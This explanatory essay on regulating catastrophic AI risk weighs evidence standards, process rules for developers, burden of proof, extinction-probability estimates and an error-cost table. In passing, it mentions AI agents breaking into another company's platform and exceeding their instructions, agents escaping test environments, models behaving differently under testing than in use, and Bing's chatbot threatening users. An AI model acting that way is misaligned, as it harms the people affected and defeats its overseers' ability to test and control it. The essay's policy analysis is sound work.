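| AI could kill everyone | Extrapolation |

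The observations make the extrapolations more credible, but nobody can calculate by how much. If an agent breaks into another company's platform, that shows it can exceed its instructions and defeat some defences, but not that it would keep control of the platform once engineers noticed or that it had any goal beyond finishing its task.

### Strong evidence before costly rules

Supporters of "evidence-based AI policy" want a high standard of proof for costly rules. Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress opposed SB 1047 partly because they saw "little scientific evidence" that advanced models cause mass casualties. The investor Martin Casado argued that governments should first understand AI's marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds beyond that of existing computer systems. Rishi Bommasani and sixteen other researchers wrote in 2024 that evidence of the risks should meet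 "a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt "highly committal" policies. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes all three statements to argue against them.

The best argument for this position is based on the harm a ban can do. As soon as a model is banned, people lose whatever medicines or software repairs it would have helped to produce. The benefit of the ban is uncertain and may be small. If a novice can already do nine tenths of the work of making a weapon with a library and a search engine, restricting the model affects only the last tenth. A government that can ban a technology on weak evidence can also misuse that power.

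The "significant risk" finding from the Benzene case shows what such a standard would require. An agency could easily reach a high enough number. The median expert in the 2026 survey estimated that, if AI progresses slowly, there is a 1 percent chance by 2050 of a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity. An average person's chance of dying in it would be at least 1 percent of one tenth, or 1 in 1,000, the level Justice Stevens thought might well be significant. But the agency would also have to explain where the 1 percent came from, and a court could not check the reasoning behind a survey answer.

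An agency could make a much stronger case for rules on break-ins by AI agents. Suppose companies run agents a billion times a year, one run in 10 million ends in a break-in, and the average break-in costs $2 million. The expected loss is $200 million a year, so the agency could defend a rule that cost $50 million and prevented half of that loss. An agency required to show strong evidence could therefore issue rules on containing agents today, provided it could obtain the companies' logs, but it probably could not ban superintelligence.

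### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues begin their reply by noting that the companies hold the logs. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, they write, the company fixed the problem but never published a report explaining it. They add that some harms are much easier to measure than others, and that many researchers depend on industry funding. A policy that relies only on existing evidence will therefore neglect harms that companies conceal or laboratories cannot reproduce.

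A rule that requires evidence of past harm will neglect disasters without precedent. The space shuttle *Challenger* completed nine flights before it exploded in 1986. A shuttle with a 1 in 10 chance of exploding on each flight would still complete nine flights about 39 percent of the time, so a short clean record is weak evidence of safety.

Casper and colleagues compare some calls for more evidence to the tobacco industry's delaying tactics. They point out that five of the 2024 article's seventeen authors had ties to AI companies that the article did not disclose. These ties are a good reason to check the article's reasoning, but they do not refute it, and a sincere scientist may call for more evidence in the same words as a lobbyist.

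Casper and colleagues' better argument distinguishes two types of regulation. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, and Casper and colleagues accept that scientific uncertainty can be a reason to postpone them. Process rules govern how developers work, for example by requiring them to register models, assess risks, report incidents and document how they would shut a system down. They argue that uncertainty is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because these rules produce the missing evidence. In February 2025 they listed fifteen such measures and found that the United States had fully adopted only one, a national AI institute.

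A legal duty to keep records matters because companies otherwise have a reason not to keep them. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning firms that an engineer's email about a design danger may later help a plaintiff win. If every developer must document known dangers, a company that does so carefully is no longer at a disadvantage, and courts can compare its practices with those of its competitors.

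This position is closer to evidence-based policy than it appears from the argument over it. Bommasani later helped lead the writing of California's 2025 report, which treats modelling, simulations and historical comparisons as evidence, along with observed harm. The report also recommends rules that would generate more evidence. The remaining dispute is mostly about when to stop a developer from doing something.

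Process rules have downsides too. Casper and colleagues call the downside of registration practically negligible, which is fair for filing a form but less so for an independent audit of every frontier model. A government can also collect reports for years without acting on them. Legislators could reduce that risk by stating in advance which findings would trigger a stricter rule.

Companies can already volunteer evidence when US agencies ask for public comments. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. Among comments of equal length, those from governments, universities, civil society groups and trade associations contained 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as those from businesses. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses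 did. About 42 percent of all citations to research articles were to preprints, papers that had not yet passed peer review, and the study found no reliable difference between groups in this share.

They had also expected businesses to cite their own work more than other commenters did, but found no clear difference. Of the 779 commenters, 38 organisations of several kinds made 55 percent of all self-citations.

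Tran and colleagues conclude that businesses' comments conflict with the businesses' own calls for evidence-based policy. This only weakly supports the complaint that companies keep evidence to themselves, because the researchers counted citations and excluded attached reports. A company that described its own test results without a citation, or attached them in a report, would seem to have offered little evidence. The researchers also could not tell whether any of the evidence changed a rule.

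### Moving the burden to developers

Reporting rules leave open what should happen while the evidence is incomplete. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that the precautionary principle is a general principle of international law. They argue that this principle, combined with the human right to life, obliges states to reduce the risk of extinction from AI even though scientists disagree about how large that risk is.

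This duty falls on governments, but they could meet it by requiring developers to show that a model is safe before release, as drug companies must for a new medicine. Developers create the risk, profit from it and hold most of the data, so they are best able to resolve the doubt. The experts Saeri and colleagues surveyed also considered AI users and the public the most vulnerable, and assigned the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments and other rule-makers.

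Druzin and colleagues rely partly on general agreement that the risk is not zero. That would not have satisfied the European judges in *Pfizer*, who ruled that officials could not act on purely hypothetical risks or aim for zero risk. The German sliding scale is more promising for their argument. It would first require a coherent account of the danger, and AI researchers could offer a stronger one than the collider's critics did, because many leading scientists take the danger seriously and recent incidents support parts of the account.

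If a court accepted the account, the state would have to take precautions unless science "practically excluded" the catastrophe. Even the sceptics in the 2023 study put the chance at 0.12 percent, which is too high to meet that test. A government could answer that this figure is a guess about the distant future and that its own advisers find the theory unsound, and German judges might defer to the government. They would also leave it considerable freedom to choose the precautions.

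Shifting the burden of proof to developers works only if they can meet it. Nobody can prove that a model will never contribute to a disaster, but a developer can test something narrower, such as whether an agent escapes from its test environment. If the agent doesn't escape in n independent trials, the developer can be 95 percent confident that the true escape rate is below about 3/n. To show a rate below 1 in 10,000, the developer would need about 30,000 trials without an escape. Even this would prove little if the model behaved differently in tests than in use.

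### Whether to use extinction probabilities at all

The Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would keep estimates of extinction risk out of policy. In their book *AI Snake Oil*, which Casper and colleagues quote, they call the idea of estimating such a probability "not meaningful" because there are no past data to calibrate it. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from millions of earlier crashes, and an astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path from the laws of motion, but forecasters of AI extinction have neither past cases nor established laws to work from.

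Waiting will not resolve the disagreement between the superforecasters, who put the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38 percent, and the experts, who put it at 3 percent. If humanity survives until 2100, that will favour the superforecasters' estimate by a factor of only 0.9962/0.97, or about 1.03.

A *Daubert*-style screen would exclude many of the same numbers. The survey researchers could testify about what 272 experts believe, since a well-run survey measures that reliably, but their results would not fit the question of how likely a catastrophe is. A scientist's estimate of a 25 percent chance would fail on reliability without a method that others could check. A superforecaster has a measured error rate, but only for questions that resolved within a few years. Testimony about actual escapes would be easier to admit.

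One reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that officials' decisions imply probabilities even when they refuse to state them. An official who will not spend $1 to prevent a possible $1,000 harm is acting as if its probability were below 0.1 percent. This reply is correct, but it doesn't make anyone's estimate of the probability more reliable.

Planned Obsolescence, a blog whose author is very worried about AI, gives a more sympathetic reply. The post compares scientific standards to the rules of evidence, which make courts ignore some good evidence because people are biased. The author expects that if governments relaxed those standards, they would ban vaccines before they passed sensible laws on AI. But the author also worries that science may be too slow. Svante Arrhenius first estimated in 1896 how much human emissions would warm the climate, roughly eighty years before anything like a consensus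 emerged. In AI, a finding can go out of date within months. One 2025 trial suggested that AI tools slowed programmers down, but when researchers tried to study newer tools, participants dropped out or changed their tasks to avoid working without AI.

Lohn suggests asking experts for more than a probability. If you have seen only three of a die's six sides, one with a star and two blank, then between one and four of the six sides have a star. Lohn calls 1/6 the Belief that a star will come up, meaning the strength of the evidence for it, and 4/6 the Plausibility, meaning what remains after subtracting the evidence against it. The gap between them is ignorance. Judging by the three visible sides alone would give a probability of 1/3, which hides how much is unknown.

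The same method can show what two experts disagree about. Each expert divides a total of 1 among evidence for a catastrophe, evidence against it and ignorance. The probability of a catastrophe is the evidence for it divided by the sum of the evidence for and against. A sceptic who answers 0.0005, 0.4995 and 0.5 has a probability of 0.1 percent. A concerned expert who answers 0.0005, 0.0015 and 0.998 has a probability of 25 percent. They agree about the evidence for a catastrophe but differ over how much evidence there is against it.

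Belief and Plausibility correspond loosely to different legal tests. An American agency that must find a significant risk needs evidence for the danger, so a Belief of 0.0005 would be a serious weakness. The German test is whether science has excluded the danger, so the relevant figure is the concerned expert's Plausibility of 0.9985.

The method doesn't determine which test to use, and its results can vary widely. Lohn combines two imaginary experts who are 15 and 20 percent certain of catastrophe. If the remaining 85 and 80 percent represent ignorance, their combined Belief is 0.32 and the Plausibility is 1. If they represent evidence against a catastrophe, both figures are 0.042 under one standard method. Lohn therefore wants policymakers to ask every expert how strong the evidence is on each side, but acknowledges that the answers would still be attempts to quantify the unknowable.

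### The formula with low and high estimates

If officials use probabilities anyway, the error-cost formula shows when the disagreement matters. A rule is worth adopting if the probability p is greater than the rule's cost divided by the harm it would prevent. The table combines the two groups' final estimates from the 2023 study with invented costs, measured in units where an existential catastrophe is a harm of 1,000,000.

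| Rule | Cost | Share of harm prevented | Adopt if p is above | Sceptics (0.12%) | Concerned (20%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Register models and report incidents | 1 | 1% | 0.01% | Adopt | Adopt |
| Official approval before release | 1,000 | 20% | 0.5% | Reject | Adopt |
| Ten-year halt | 100,000 | 40% | 25% | Reject | Reject |

Given these costs, sceptics and the concerned can agree to adopt reporting rules and reject a long halt, even if they disagree about extinction. They still disagree about requiring approval before release. New evidence is unlikely to change that soon, because answering a question expected to close about 5 percent of the gap by 2030 would leave the groups on opposite sides of the 0.5 percent threshold.

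The results also depend on how much harm each rule would prevent, which is as uncertain as p. If a halt prevented 80 percent of the harm instead of 40, its threshold would fall to 12.5 percent and the concerned group would support it. But a halt might prevent much less if developers in other countries continued their work.

The formula stops being useful when the loss becomes too large. Some philosophers count everyone who might live in the future among the victims of extinction. If that makes the catastrophe a thousand times worse, the threshold for the ten-year halt falls from 25 percent to 0.025 percent, and even the sceptics should support the halt. As with the collider, the same reasoning would justify extreme measures against almost any remote danger.
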